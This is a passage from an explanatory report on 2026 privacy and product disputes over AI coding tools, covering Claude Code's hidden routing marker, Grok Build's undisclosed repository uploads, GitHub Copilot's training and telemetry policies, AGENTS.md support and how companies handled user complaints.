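Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, replied on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". He added that Anthropic had approved the change removing the marker, and that the change was due in the next day's release.

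The stated purpose is easy to believe. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). All three companies' names were among the keywords. In June, about a week before the marker became public, Anthropic accused Alibaba of carrying out the "largest known distillation attack" against its models, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

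It's harder to judge whether Anthropic had already planned the removal. Claude Code's development is private, so outsiders couldn't check when someone had proposed the change, as they could with VS Code's co-author line. The marker was still in a client that Anthropic signed the day before Thereallo's post. The company had left an experiment it no longer needed in its customers' software for some time.

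### The objection to hiding it

Thereallo thought it made sense for Anthropic to look for resellers and didn't consider the feature malicious, but objected that Anthropic could have used a labelled, documented telemetry field and mentioned it in the release notes. LegitMichel777 called the marker "a fundamental violation of user trust" and, in the title of the Reddit post, spyware. Schmalbach thought the post described the mechanism correctly but preferred the term "covert route fingerprinting".

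A reseller could find and delete a labelled field, because requests pass through its server before they reach Anthropic. Anthropic had made a similar argument for hiding Fable 5's limits. Thereallo anticipated this objection to a labelled field and argued that any serious adversary could defeat the hidden marker too. That's probably true, but the marker could still be useful if it catches careless resellers.

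Schmalbach suggested that Anthropic compromise by telling users that prompts may include information about how a request was routed, without explaining where or how. This would have answered much of the criticism without helping resellers much, since they presumably assumed that Anthropic was looking for them anyway and would still have had to find the marker. Fable 5's system card had taken much the same approach to that model's limits. Anthropic apologised for the secrecy of those limits on June 10, but still kept distributing a client with an undisclosed marker for almost three more weeks.

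No one has shown that the marker did much harm. Thereallo's main concern was that it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe", which is a fair point about a program that can read a user's files and run commands. Few users check what the client sends, so most rely on Anthropic's description of its telemetry. LegitMichel777 warned of remote control and stolen data, but both would depend on the access Claude Code already has to a user's machine, and the marker didn't expand it.

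Anthropic said much less about the marker than it had about Claude Code's loss of quality in April. According to Malwarebytes, Anthropic had not published a detailed postmortem as of July 7.

### The removal and China's warning

Anthropic removed the marker by early July, though the exact version is uncertain. Shihipar's promise is consistent with its removal in version 2.1.198. *Claude Code 2.1.198* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026) dates that release to July 1 but doesn't mention the marker in its summary.

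A Chinese government warning suggests a slightly earlier removal. On July 8 the National Vulnerability Database, which China's industry ministry manages, warned that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a security "backdoor". That range excludes 2.1.197, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026) dates to June 29, the day before Thereallo's post. If that version lacked the marker, Anthropic had begun the removal before the public complaints, as Shihipar implied. But the agency may have listed only the versions that developers had already tested.

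Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that the agency called Claude Code "a serious threat" to Chinese users. The agency said that a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information to a remote server without users' consent, and advised them to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. The advice to upgrade is evidence that Anthropic had kept its promise, since the agency had no obvious reason to help the company.

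The published code sent out a few facts about the user's settings. It contained no backdoor in the usual sense of a hidden way into a system. The agency was right that users hadn't agreed to send this information, but its warning made it sound much more extensive than it was. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic responded that the supposed backdoor was an experimental measure against abuse and that the company didn't permit the use of Claude Code in China. Many developers there use it anyway, with foreign phone numbers and credit cards.

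Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused weeks earlier, told its employees to stop using Claude Code from July 10 because of the backdoor risk. Official bodies outside China seem to have done little in response. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry, *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), but an AI wrote the summary, and the OECD says the monitor doesn't represent its official views.

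## Grok Build uploads whole repositories (July 2026)

Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, copied users' entire projects to the company's cloud storage, including files the model had never opened. This was far more than Claude Code's hidden marker had revealed, which was a few facts about a user's settings. A researcher using the name cereblab recorded the agent's network traffic and published the evidence on July 12, 2026, in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*. Within three days SpaceXAI had switched off the uploads, promised to delete the data and released the client's source code.

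SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. In late 2026 SpaceX also gave the name Grok Build to Cursor, a coding tool it had bought. This case concerns the earlier Grok Build, which runs in a terminal.

### Recovering a file the model never read

cereblab ran version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login and routed its traffic through an intercepting proxy, which recorded where each request went, how large it was, whether the server accepted it and what it contained.

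Before each test, cereblab planted files containing a unique piece of text, often called a canary. If that text turned up in the traffic, it could only have come from the planted file. One of the planted files was a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and cereblab filled it with fake ones.

Grok Build sent the conversation to the model, as any cloud-based agent must, but it also sent data to a storage service. Text inside the program identified the destination as a Google Cloud bucket called grok-code-session-traces. When Grok Build read the `.env` file, it sent the fake password unredacted to both places. cereblab accepted that an agent has to send the files it reads, but objected that Grok Build didn't redact secrets and stored a second copy.

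The most important test used a real codebase. cereblab planted a marked file in it, then told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to read or open any files. The client sent a 152,102-byte Git bundle, a single file containing a repository and its history, to storage, and the server accepted it. cereblab ran `git clone`, the command developers use to copy a project from GitHub, on the captured bundle and got back a repository with 47 files and four commits. The planted file was among them, with its marker intact. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

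The capture doesn't show that the model disobeyed its instructions, though many people concluded that it had. *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an article from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, correctly makes this point. In a control run with nearly the same prompt, cereblab found no trace of an unopened file in the model's traffic, so the model probably followed its instructions. The client copied the repository separately, and no instruction to the model would have stopped it.

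### The ratio of 27,800 to 1

To see how much Grok Build would upload, cereblab gave it a repository containing about 12 GB of random files. Random data barely compresses, so the size of an upload is a good guide to how much material it contains. Before cereblab stopped the run, the client had sent 73 pieces of about 75 MB each to storage, a total of 5,476,083,317 bytes. Its five requests to the model totaled 196,705 bytes.

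5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,839

The upload couldn't have been a log of what the model had read. Even if the requests to the model had contained only file contents, they would have totaled just 0.0036% of the data the client sent to storage. In smaller tests, the amount uploaded grew with the size of the repository. In the large test, the uploads continued after the company's server began refusing model requests because cereblab had used up a free quota.

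The proof that Grok Build copied a whole repository comes from the much smaller bundle, which cereblab captured in full and could open. It contained the project's files and history, including a file the model had no reason to touch. The client was most likely copying the 12 GB repository in the same way, but the 5.5 GB it sent doesn't prove this on its own, because less than half of the repository had gone out when cereblab stopped and the surviving log records only sizes.

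The ratio became the most quoted number in the story, often with the wrong meaning. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* describes it as how much more data Grok Build sent than the coding task required. But cereblab hadn't recorded what the task was, and the ratio was high mainly because the repository was enormous. In the bundle test, the whole upload was smaller than the model traffic in the 12 GB run. A developer with a small project would have seen a much lower ratio, though Grok Build would still have copied the whole project. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives a ratio of 26,000, which comes from dividing rounded figures.

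### What the test left open

cereblab listed what the captures did not prove. They showed that SpaceXAI had received and stored the code, but not that it had trained a model on it. cereblab had kept no logs of the smaller size tests and hadn't tried every type of account or combination of settings. Nor had cereblab tested whether the client uploaded files that Git was set to ignore, or whether it would have blanked out a password in a more realistic format.

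cereblab had also looked for a description of the uploads only in the installation script and quickstart materials, and acknowledged that it might exist elsewhere. It wasn't in one obvious place. xAI's *Enterprise Deployments*, dated June 16, follows a session's data through six phases without mentioning a repository upload. It describes Google's storage address only as a fallback for downloading the program. A cautious company might have blocked that address, but most of the uploads cereblab captured went through the address that carried requests to the model, which xAI listed as required.

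cereblab had at first reached the opposite conclusion, that large uploads failed and the client deleted them from the user's disk. A tool that measured the network use of a single process had shown less than 1 MB leaving the machine. But a separate process could handle the uploads, and some data could go straight to Google, so the tool had missed them. cereblab retracted the conclusion after capturing the traffic. cereblab also dropped an argument in the other direction, based on the client's upload folder emptying itself, because the folder empties whether an upload succeeds or fails.

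Other users soon found signs of the same behaviour. A user called wetlink checked an identical copy of the program on another Mac and described the results in a comment on cereblab's analysis. The logs showed 339 queued uploads from four repositories, and one session had covered someone's entire home directory. Queued uploads are weaker evidence than captured ones, but these came from ordinary use rather than a test. Two more users told The Stack, for its article *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*, that their logs appeared to show uploads of private repositories.

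Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who reported that Grok Build had uploaded "my SSH keys, my password manager database" and personal photos from their home directory. The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum, reported that the bundle excluded files that Git ignored and had never committed. That should be true of a Git bundle, but a home directory usually isn't a Git repository. The logs that wetlink examined contain references to a different archive format, so the exclusion may not apply to everything Grok Build uploaded.

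### Other agents under the same test

cereblab's readers immediately asked whether other agents did this too. According to The Hacker News, cereblab ran a comparison and found that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but reached a usage quota before finishing a realistic task, so that result was incomplete.

The Stochastic Parrot repeated the comparison in October with newer versions. It ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI three times each, with canaries in four places, and found neither a canary nor a bundle in any request. The largest upload unrelated to the model was about 400 KB of usage measurements from Codex, with no file contents. All nine runs used the same prompt, machine and default settings, so they can't rule out uploads under other conditions. But Grok Build had uploaded whole repositories under much the same conditions, so the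 practice was probably unusual.

Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* compares the documentation of five agents instead. It reports that Cursor also sends more code than a task needs, because it uploads a project in chunks to build a search index. Cursor discloses this and, according to its documentation, discards the readable text afterwards. Arize sells software that records what coding agents do, so it benefits from readers' worries about them. Its distinction between disclosed and undisclosed uploads is still useful, because users who know about Cursor's index can decide whether to turn it on.

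### SpaceXAI's response, July 13 to 15

On Monday, July 13, cereblab's copy of Grok Build stopped uploading to storage. The Hacker News reports that cereblab ran it six more times and saw no uploads. The program was still version 0.2.93, but SpaceXAI's server was now sending it the flag `disable_codebase_upload: true`. Another developer, Peter Dedene, received the same flag, so the change wasn't limited to cereblab's account. SpaceXAI had turned the uploads off without updating the program and could have turned them on again the same way. The upload code was still in version 0.2.99.

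The same day, SpaceXAI said on X that it never kept code from customers with zero data retention, an arrangement for business teams and developers who use its API. It told other users to type `/privacy` in the client, which would turn off retention and delete data they had already sent. Musk promised to have all previously uploaded user data "completely and utterly deleted".

SpaceXAI didn't explain why it had wanted whole repositories. The closest it came was a post in which Musk said that keeping "some amount of data" helps with debugging. Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, quoted the post in *The Pulse* and replied that Git history and secrets are of no use for that. This is probably too strong, because the archive names in wetlink's logs suggest that the client saved the code before and after each turn, which would help an engineer reproduce a fault. The saved code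 would also make good training data. SpaceXAI could have asked before collecting the code for either purpose.

By July 14, cereblab had tested `/privacy` with the proxy and found that it controlled whether SpaceXAI kept the data, not whether the client sent it, so users who typed the command were relying on SpaceXAI to discard what it received. Arize adds that the client was still sending full session traces during this test, which seems to conflict with the six runs that sent nothing to storage. The tests may have used different versions or settings.

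Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the uploads concerning and hinted at the advantages of Codex, whose client is open source. Gergely reports that a few hours later, Musk promised to open-source Grok Build too. SpaceXAI did so on July 15. Its announcement, *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), presents the release as a way to make the product more robust and doesn't mention the uploads.

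The release was hurried. Willison counted 844,530 lines of code in a single commit, so readers couldn't see when the upload feature was added or who had approved it. Gergely quotes an engineer, Elliot Arledge, who found that the project's tests didn't compile and produced more than 190 errors. After Arledge fixed the errors, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed.

According to *Grok Build Goes Open Source* (Vaughan, 2026), SpaceXAI also disabled issues and pull requests on the repository, so outsiders had no way to report problems there. It invited researchers to report security flaws through its bug bounty programme, which pays between $100 and $20,000. A bounty may attract skilled researchers, but their reports aren't public like issues are.

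### Did SpaceXAI respect users' choices?

With the release, SpaceXAI published a fuller statement, which Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* reproduces. The company acknowledged that retention had been on by default during the early beta, except for customers with zero data retention, and said it had turned retention off for everyone from July 12. It also maintained that users had always been able to disable uploads in the client, and that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected."

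cereblab had turned off "Improve the model", the privacy setting that most users would have known about, and Grok Build had still uploaded the entire repository. The server's settings continued to include `trace_upload_enabled: true`. This happened because the setting governed whether the company could train on a user's data. Another setting controlled the upload, and changing the first had no effect on it.

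| Control | What it governed | Did it stop repository uploads? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Improve the model" | Use of data for training | No |
| `/privacy` | Whether SpaceXAI kept coding data | No |
| `disable_codebase_upload` in the user's configuration file | Repository uploads | Yes, in wetlink's test |
| The server-side flag of the same name | Repository uploads | Yes, from July 13 |

SpaceXAI's statement may therefore have been accurate for people who had set the option in the configuration file. wetlink tried to force uploads with that option set, but the client blocked them. It's unclear, though, whether SpaceXAI had told users about the option, and even people who looked for such settings found them confusing. wetlink first reported that the client ignored two related settings, then withdrew the claim later that day after realising that other settings on the same machine had overridden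 them.

The claim was misleading for most users. Users who didn't know that Grok Build was uploading their repositories had no reason to look for a way to stop it, and those who had turned off "Improve the model" could reasonably think they had nothing more to do. The statement also nearly equates retention with uploading. SpaceXAI could stop keeping the code but still receive a copy each time, and users would have to take its word that the copy wasn't kept.

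### What outsiders couldn't verify

Nobody outside SpaceXAI could confirm the deletion, and The Next Web and Arize both note that no independent audit had checked it. According to Slashdot, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to confirm that published code matched the running system for the social network X, not for Grok Build.

Deleting the data also can't undo any earlier access to it. Axios lists whether anyone had accessed the data among the open questions, along with how many users the uploads affected, which versions sent them and how long SpaceXAI stored the data. CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* adds that the company hadn't said whether it would notify the people affected. Several of these outlets advised users to replace any passwords or keys that Grok Build might have sent, including those deleted from the project long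 ago, because the bundle also contained the project's history.

Willison found remnants of the upload code in the client's published source, but the function that had sent session data now always returned an error. The Stochastic Parrot later searched the source for the name of the server-side flag and for "git bundle" and found neither. If the installed program matches this source, SpaceXAI probably could not restart the repository uploads without updating the program.

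It is harder to establish whether the published source matches the program users download. According to the project's introductory page, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the company periodically copies the source from its internal repository and distributes the finished program separately. Each copy records the internal version it came from, but outsiders can't look that version up. Users can compile the published source themselves to be sure what the client does, but this doesn't show what happens on SpaceXAI's servers.

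### After July

SpaceXAI took about two weeks to describe the July changes in its documentation. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) records that a description of Grok Build's retention rules and privacy controls first appeared on July 28. By October the company name in the documentation had changed again, and SpaceXSI's *Security* page described a client screen that asks users to let the company keep data to improve the product and its models.

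This is an improvement, because SpaceXAI now asks users before keeping their data. It also means the company hasn't given up collecting data from Grok Build. Someone would have to repeat cereblab's test on a current version to see what the client still sends.

No regulator or court appears to have acted over the uploads by early December. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry, *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), but like the one on Claude Code's marker, it has no official standing. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), had been investigating Grok over images since February, months before anyone reported the uploads. Two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November, also over sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

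Customers don't seem to have taken public action either. Gergely predicted that SpaceXAI would have to offer generous limits and very low prices before companies trusted the tool with their code. Some companies may have quietly banned it, but there is no public count. Many affected users may never have learned that they had a reason to complain, because SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have told them, even though it knew whose repositories it had received.

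## Changes that stayed despite complaints

In all six cases so far, the company undid at least part of what users objected to. The cases became well known partly for that reason, so they make complaints look more effective than they usually are. Other complaints achieved much less. GitHub kept two unpopular defaults and, in 2025, left two leading requests about Copilot unanswered. Anthropic took until September 2026 to grant what was almost certainly the most popular request on Claude Code's issue tracker.

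### Training on Copilot users' code

On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train its AI models on individuals' use of Copilot unless they opted out. GitHub listed the data it might use, including prompts, code snippets, the code around the cursor, file names and the suggestions a developer accepted. It could share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. Business and Enterprise customers were exempt because their contracts prohibited this kind of training. Anyone who had already opted out of an older data-collection setting remained opted out.

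GitHub justified the policy by arguing that real use provides better training data. After it added data from Microsoft's own employees, developers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, though GitHub didn't say how many more. It also argued that the policy matched "established industry practices".

Users objected immediately. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, relays The Register's early count of 59 thumbs-down reactions and three positive ones. Only one of the first 39 comments supported the policy, and it came from Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice president. A comment demanding that GitHub first ask for consent got 102 upvotes. Soon afterwards, HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* put the total at 172 downvotes. On Hacker News, a post by vmg12 in *If you don't opt out by Apr 24 GitHub will train* had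 503 points after about an hour, nearly as many as the February thread about Claude Code's file names got on its first day. That earlier protest won a partial reversal, so a lack of attention doesn't explain why GitHub kept the policy.

In the full title of their post, vmg12 warned that GitHub would train on "your private repos". This was partly right. Vazquez-Elsayed (2026) explained in *Copilot's April 24 Data Policy* that GitHub was collecting only what passed through Copilot, not whole repositories. But Copilot processes private code whenever a developer uses it on a private project, and GitHub could train on that code.

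A more difficult objection was that the person using Copilot makes the choice but may not own the code. A contractor who leaves the setting on could expose a client's work. GitHub offered no control for individual repositories, so a developer who wanted to protect one project had to opt out for all of them. Some organisations made their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal plans on institutional code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. Otherwise they must use a Business or Enterprise licence that the university manages. GitHub sells those licences, so this kind of response isn't much of a threat to it.

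GitHub doesn't appear to have withdrawn the policy or made it opt-in. *Copilot-Umbau* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GitHub has since planned to store chat data permanently instead of for 28 days, as part of a merger of Copilot's chat products due from September 28 at the earliest.

### Telemetry in GitHub's command-line tool

Two days before the training policy took effect, GitHub began collecting usage data from GitHub CLI, a command-line program for working with GitHub. Coding agents often run this program. GitHub (2026) announced the data collection with the release of version 2.91.0 and explained that if few people use a new command, for example, the team can make it easier to find.

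GitHub gave users a good way to check what it collects. In logging mode, the program prints the data instead of sending it. A sample in GitHub's documentation includes the command, the names of the options used, the operating system, a device identifier and a field for the coding agent that ran the command. The user in the sample has installed a skill (a set of instructions for an agent) from a public repository, so the data also includes the skill's name and source.

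Users can turn the telemetry off with one setting. GitHub exempted Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. Both measures were in the original release or its documentation, so they aren't evidence that GitHub gave in to complaints.

The main objection was that most people would never learn of the setting. It's hard to say how many users agreed, since there doesn't seem to be a public vote like the one on training. Some of the opposition came through Linux distributions. Gentoo patches its version of the program to disable the telemetry, and another developer proposed making it opt-in for NixOS. Users whose distribution turns telemetry off by default have no need to complain to GitHub.

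The telemetry was still on by default in June, and GitHub has since extended it. According to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), in September GitHub added counts of the images and videos users attach, and in October it added records of sign-ins. In September it also fixed a fault involving telemetry from some requests to Enterprise Server. GitHub's documentation had already said that it collected no telemetry there, so the program may have been sending data it shouldn't have.

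### Two unanswered requests about Copilot

In 2025, many complaints on GitHub's community forum came from people who didn't want Copilot in their projects. In *GitHub Developers Protest Forced Copilot AI Integration, Seek Alternatives*, latexr shared a summary of The Register's reporting from that September. The most popular discussion of the previous 12 months was a request for a way to block issues and pull requests written by Copilot. The second most popular was a bug report that users couldn't disable Copilot's code reviews. GitHub had not answered either.

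GitHub therefore gave no reason that anyone could argue with. In *ai op out is a lot like a free u2 album*, jsr6720 quotes The Register suggesting a commercial one. Microsoft had billions in investment to recover, and its chief executive had just told investors that Copilot had reached 20 million users. jsr6720 thought that figure was easy to reach when Copilot appeared in every app. The first request also has a practical problem. GitHub can recognise a pull request that Copilot opens under its own name, but anyone can paste AI-written code into their own pull request, so a block would have stopped only the contributions that were easiest to identify.

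GitHub has, at best, partly met both requests. By July 2026, a repository's owner could turn off issues and pull requests completely, as SpaceXAI did for Grok Build, but that shuts out people as well as Copilot. In August, GitHub stopped adding Copilot as a reviewer for new Code Quality customers, which removed one source of unwanted reviews but did not necessarily give everyone a way to refuse them. Three weeks later, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's reviews would move to a higher default effort level, which Cornelißen expected to raise some customers' costs. It is unclear whether GitHub ever replied directly to the 2025 requests.

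### The Claude Code request with 2,550 votes

In the February 2026 thread about hidden file names, one commenter told Boris Cherny that a Claude Code issue with 2,550 upvotes was clear feedback about the product's defaults. That issue had more than four times as many upvotes as the next one. The commenter almost certainly meant issue 6235, which asked Claude Code to read AGENTS.md. It can't have been the complaint about file names, which had far fewer upvotes.

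AGENTS.md is a file of project instructions, such as how to build and test the code. In *Feature Request*, DylanLIiii argued that Codex, Amp, Cursor and other agents were starting to standardise on AGENTS.md, and that Claude Code's equivalent, CLAUDE.md, was too specific to one product. Teams that used several agents had to maintain both files or link them.

Shopifreaks' *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke says he may ban Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic had closed a request for AGENTS.md support as "not planned". Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it held out. It may have had other priorities or seen little benefit in making rival agents easier to use on the same project.

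On August 25 Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, wrote on X that he might ban Claude Code at the company until it read the file. Shopify has thousands of developers working in one repository, and some folders always ended up with only one of the two instruction files. Anthropic added support 24 days later, on September 18. It may already have been working on the feature, but the timing suggests that one large customer's threat influenced Anthropic more than thousands of votes did.

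Some developers didn't want the feature. In *I don't want AGENTS.md*, Sarajčić (2026) argued that planning, coding and reviewing agents have different jobs and shouldn't share instructions. A reviewer given the same guidance as the coding agent may also adopt its assumptions. That is a good argument against using one file for everything, but a project that agrees can leave the file out.

Claude Code's new support for AGENTS.md also had gaps. In *Claude Code が AGENTS.md を読むようになった。ただし1回目のセッションでは読まれない*, suwa_nobu put a different password in each instruction file, disabled Claude's file-reading tools and asked it to list every password in its instructions. Claude listed the one in AGENTS.md only from the second session onward. If a developer added a private CLAUDE.local.md file, Claude stopped reading the team's AGENTS.md. Anthropic had documented both limits.

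Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, ran a similar test with telemetry disabled, and Claude never loaded AGENTS.md or gave a warning. The feature depended on a server-side flag, which the client doesn't fetch when telemetry is off. Szypowicz objected that a privacy setting shouldn't affect whether a program reads a file on the user's own disk. Users could still get Claude to load the file by creating a CLAUDE.md containing the single line `@AGENTS.md`, but the new feature was supposed to make that extra file unnecessary.

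It's unclear whether Anthropic has since removed the dependence on telemetry. The feature does what many teams asked for. In October, GitHub's command-line project deleted its CLAUDE.md in favour of AGENTS.md.

### Why the pressure failed

These complaints may have failed or taken so long to work because the company had too much to lose by giving in, because an opt-out divided the objectors, or because leaving was too hard.

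| Dispute | What the company could lose | Could users avoid the problem? | What leaving involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot training | Training data | Yes, for their own use of Copilot | Choosing another coding tool |
| Command-line telemetry | Usage statistics | Yes | Giving up GitHub's own tool, but not GitHub |
| Copilot's issues and pull requests | Some use of Copilot | Only by shutting out people too | Moving the project to another site |
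| AGENTS.md support | Unclear | Yes, with an extra file | Choosing another agent |

GitHub probably kept the training policy mainly because the data was valuable. It had already seen better results from Microsoft's data, and asking for consent first would have limited it to data from developers who bothered to volunteer. One commenter in vmg12's thread had predicted since 2023 that companies able to read their users' data would eventually train on it, because the incentives were "too strong to resist". This explanation is weaker for the telemetry, because usage statistics are helpful but GitHub had managed without them before April.

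The opt-outs probably weakened both protests. vmg12's post linked to the setting, and Vazquez-Elsayed's article was largely a guide to using it. The people who cared most could opt out in a minute, while those who never heard of the setting had no reason to complain. But protests can also fail when there is no opt-out. Maintainers had no way to block only Copilot, and GitHub still didn't answer them.

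The difficulty of leaving fits their case better. A project on GitHub has years of discussions there, and its contributors already have accounts. Some maintainers considered moving, but each would have had to persuade a whole project to follow. Copilot is easier to replace, so the difficulty of leaving explains less about the training policy. Lütke's threat also supports the explanation, because leaving was easier in his case. He could take thousands of developers away at once, and Anthropic knew that rival agents already read the file.

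The requests were also at a disadvantage because they asked for something new. Anthropic had to defend hiding file names because it had just made that change, but a company can ignore a feature request without defending anything, and users may never find out whether it considered the idea.

### Who controls the places where users complain

Companies run many of the places where users complain about them. On its own issue tracker, a company can close a report, mark it as a duplicate or label it "not planned". For example, Anthropic closed issue 42796, which was about Claude Code's loss of quality. A bot on Claude Code's tracker also flags likely duplicates and closes them after a few days unless someone objects.

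Anthropic has a strong case for automating some of its issue triage. Stella Laurenzo's issue of April 2 was number 42796, and the one Szypowicz cited in September was number 95690. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so the two together had grown by roughly 300 a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take 25 hours a day. AI has also made it easy to write long reports, like the one in issue 42796, that take a lot of work to check. GitHub's command-line team uses automated triage too.

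Closing true duplicates can help users by gathering votes and evidence in one place. But similar complaints can have different causes, as they did when Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026. A program that matched those reports by symptom could easily have merged them and hidden the differences that engineers needed.

Companies also direct some reports to private channels. In September, GitHub's command-line team updated its guidance to prioritise HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, in a release that also fixed four vulnerabilities. Private reporting is normal for security flaws because a public report could help attackers before a fix is ready. It is harder to justify for complaints about privacy or default settings, because other users need to know about the problem and can help confirm it.

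GitHub hosts protests against itself on its community forum. It left the downvotes on the training policy visible, but the two Copilot requests rose to the top of the forum without getting a reply. A company can therefore leave criticism up and still ignore it. Moderators sometimes have good reason to step in. In the February thread about file names, some users moved from criticising the change to attacking the Anthropic employee who had answered them, and one wanted that employee kept away from public-facing work. Hacker News's moderation is easier to trust than a company's moderation of its own critics, because none of the companies in these disputes runs the site.

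JetBrains, which makes programming tools, went further in 2025 and removed negative reviews of its AI Assistant from its own plugin marketplace. It said it had removed reviews that broke its rules or described problems it had since fixed. Old reviews can mislead buyers, but JetBrains decided for itself which problems in its own product counted as fixed, and buyers couldn't read the removed reviews to judge for themselves. Labelling each review with the version it described would have been a fairer way to handle outdated ones.

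Anthropic has also used copyright notices to control access to Claude Code's source. In 2025 it had GitHub remove a readable copy that a developer had made by unpacking the client, and it sent more notices after the leak of March 2026. Anthropic owns the code and hadn't released it under an open licence. After the leak, it could also cite safety as a reason for removing copies, because of the malware in fake ones.

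The notices don't seem to have stopped people from inspecting the client. Szypowicz published a few lines from version 2.1.280 to show that AGENTS.md support depended on a flag, and the developers who exposed the hidden marker had published similar extracts. People who know about the notices may still be unsure how much code they can safely publish, which is one reason for proposals to give testers legal protection. Open-source tools largely avoid this problem. GitHub's command-line program has an MIT licence, so Gentoo didn't need permission to remove the telemetry and distribute the modified version.

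## How well complaints work: the cases compared

The six cases contain eight separate disputes, three of them about Copilot. Complaints had some effect in all eight, but the companies differed in how fast they responded and how much they undid. Five measures make the disputes easier to compare. Discovery time runs from the day a change reached users to the first public report of it by an outsider. Response time runs from the first widely read complaint to the company's first concession, whether a release or a definite promise. The other three measures are how much the company reversed, whether outsiders could verify the reversal, and whether the same company did something similar before or afterwards.

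| Change | Discovery time | Response time | Extent of reversal | Could outsiders verify it? | Something similar by the same company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's hidden file names | Under 2 weeks | Before the story reached Hacker News | Partial: names available as an option | Yes | Yes, hidden thinking in March |
| Claude Code's loss of quality | Days, for the symptoms | 5 days to the first reversal, 3 weeks to an explanation | Full for the three causes Anthropic named | Partly | Yes, in 2025 |
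| Copilot's tips | 6 days | Same day | Full for new pull requests | Yes | Yes, the next two rows |
| Copilot as co-author | About 2 weeks at most | Days | Full, but false credits remain | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot as reviewer | Unknown | Unclear; 18 days after launch | Nearly full | Yes, by customers | Yes |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | Same day, from Anthropic's own document | About 1 day | Partial: the limits stayed, with a notice | Only when a notice appears | Yes, the hidden marker |
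| Claude Code's hidden marker | 89 days | About 1 day | Full | Yes | Yes, Fable 5's limits |
| Grok Build's uploads | Unknown | 1 day | Uploads stopped, deletion promised | Uploads yes, deletion no | None known |

The response time for Claude Code's loss of quality is measured from Stella Laurenzo's issue of April 2, although users had been complaining for weeks. The last column depends on how broadly you define "similar". For example, Anthropic's marker and Fable 5's limits worked in completely different ways, but Anthropic meant to hide both from users.

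### Why some changes take months to find

People fairly quickly found changes that affected their screens or shared code, usually without looking for them. They could use public records to trace a change, but rarely learned of it that way. Anyone could have read the pull request for the co-author default on the day Microsoft merged it, but the complaints began only after developers saw false credits in their commits. Copilot's tips had been searchable on GitHub for ten months before Zach Manson complained about one.

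Claude Code's marker lasted much longer because users had no reason to notice it, and somebody had to read the client's code to find it. Grok Build's uploads may have gone on even longer, but outsiders can't tell when they began.

When quality falls, users often notice within days but can't tell why. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) report that users typically blame the model when an update makes an agent worse. To measure the client's effect, they ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, on the same 50 programming tasks. They hosted the model themselves and never changed it, so any difference between releases had to come from the client or from chance.

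The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant improvement over time. But average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. Between two releases a day apart, it rose by 52%, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. The researchers attributed that jump mainly to two pull requests, which rewrote the agent's search tools and changed how it passed their output to the model. Both had passed the project's automated checks.

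An individual user would have trouble measuring a small loss of quality. Each release was run twice on every task, and the two runs had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that a user running each of two releases 100 times could reliably tell them apart only if they differed by at least about seven percentage points. The word limits that Anthropic withdrew in April had lowered one test score by 3%. Token use is easier to track, which may help explain why some users experienced Claude Code's caching bug mainly as a problem with their usage limits.

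The experiment tested one agent with one fairly small model on bugs in Python projects, so the effects could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But other agents change just as often. During the period the researchers studied, OpenAI released about 12 versions of Codex a week and Google about 10 of Gemini CLI, so a user who notices a problem on Friday may have installed several updates since Monday.

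### Why some responses take only hours

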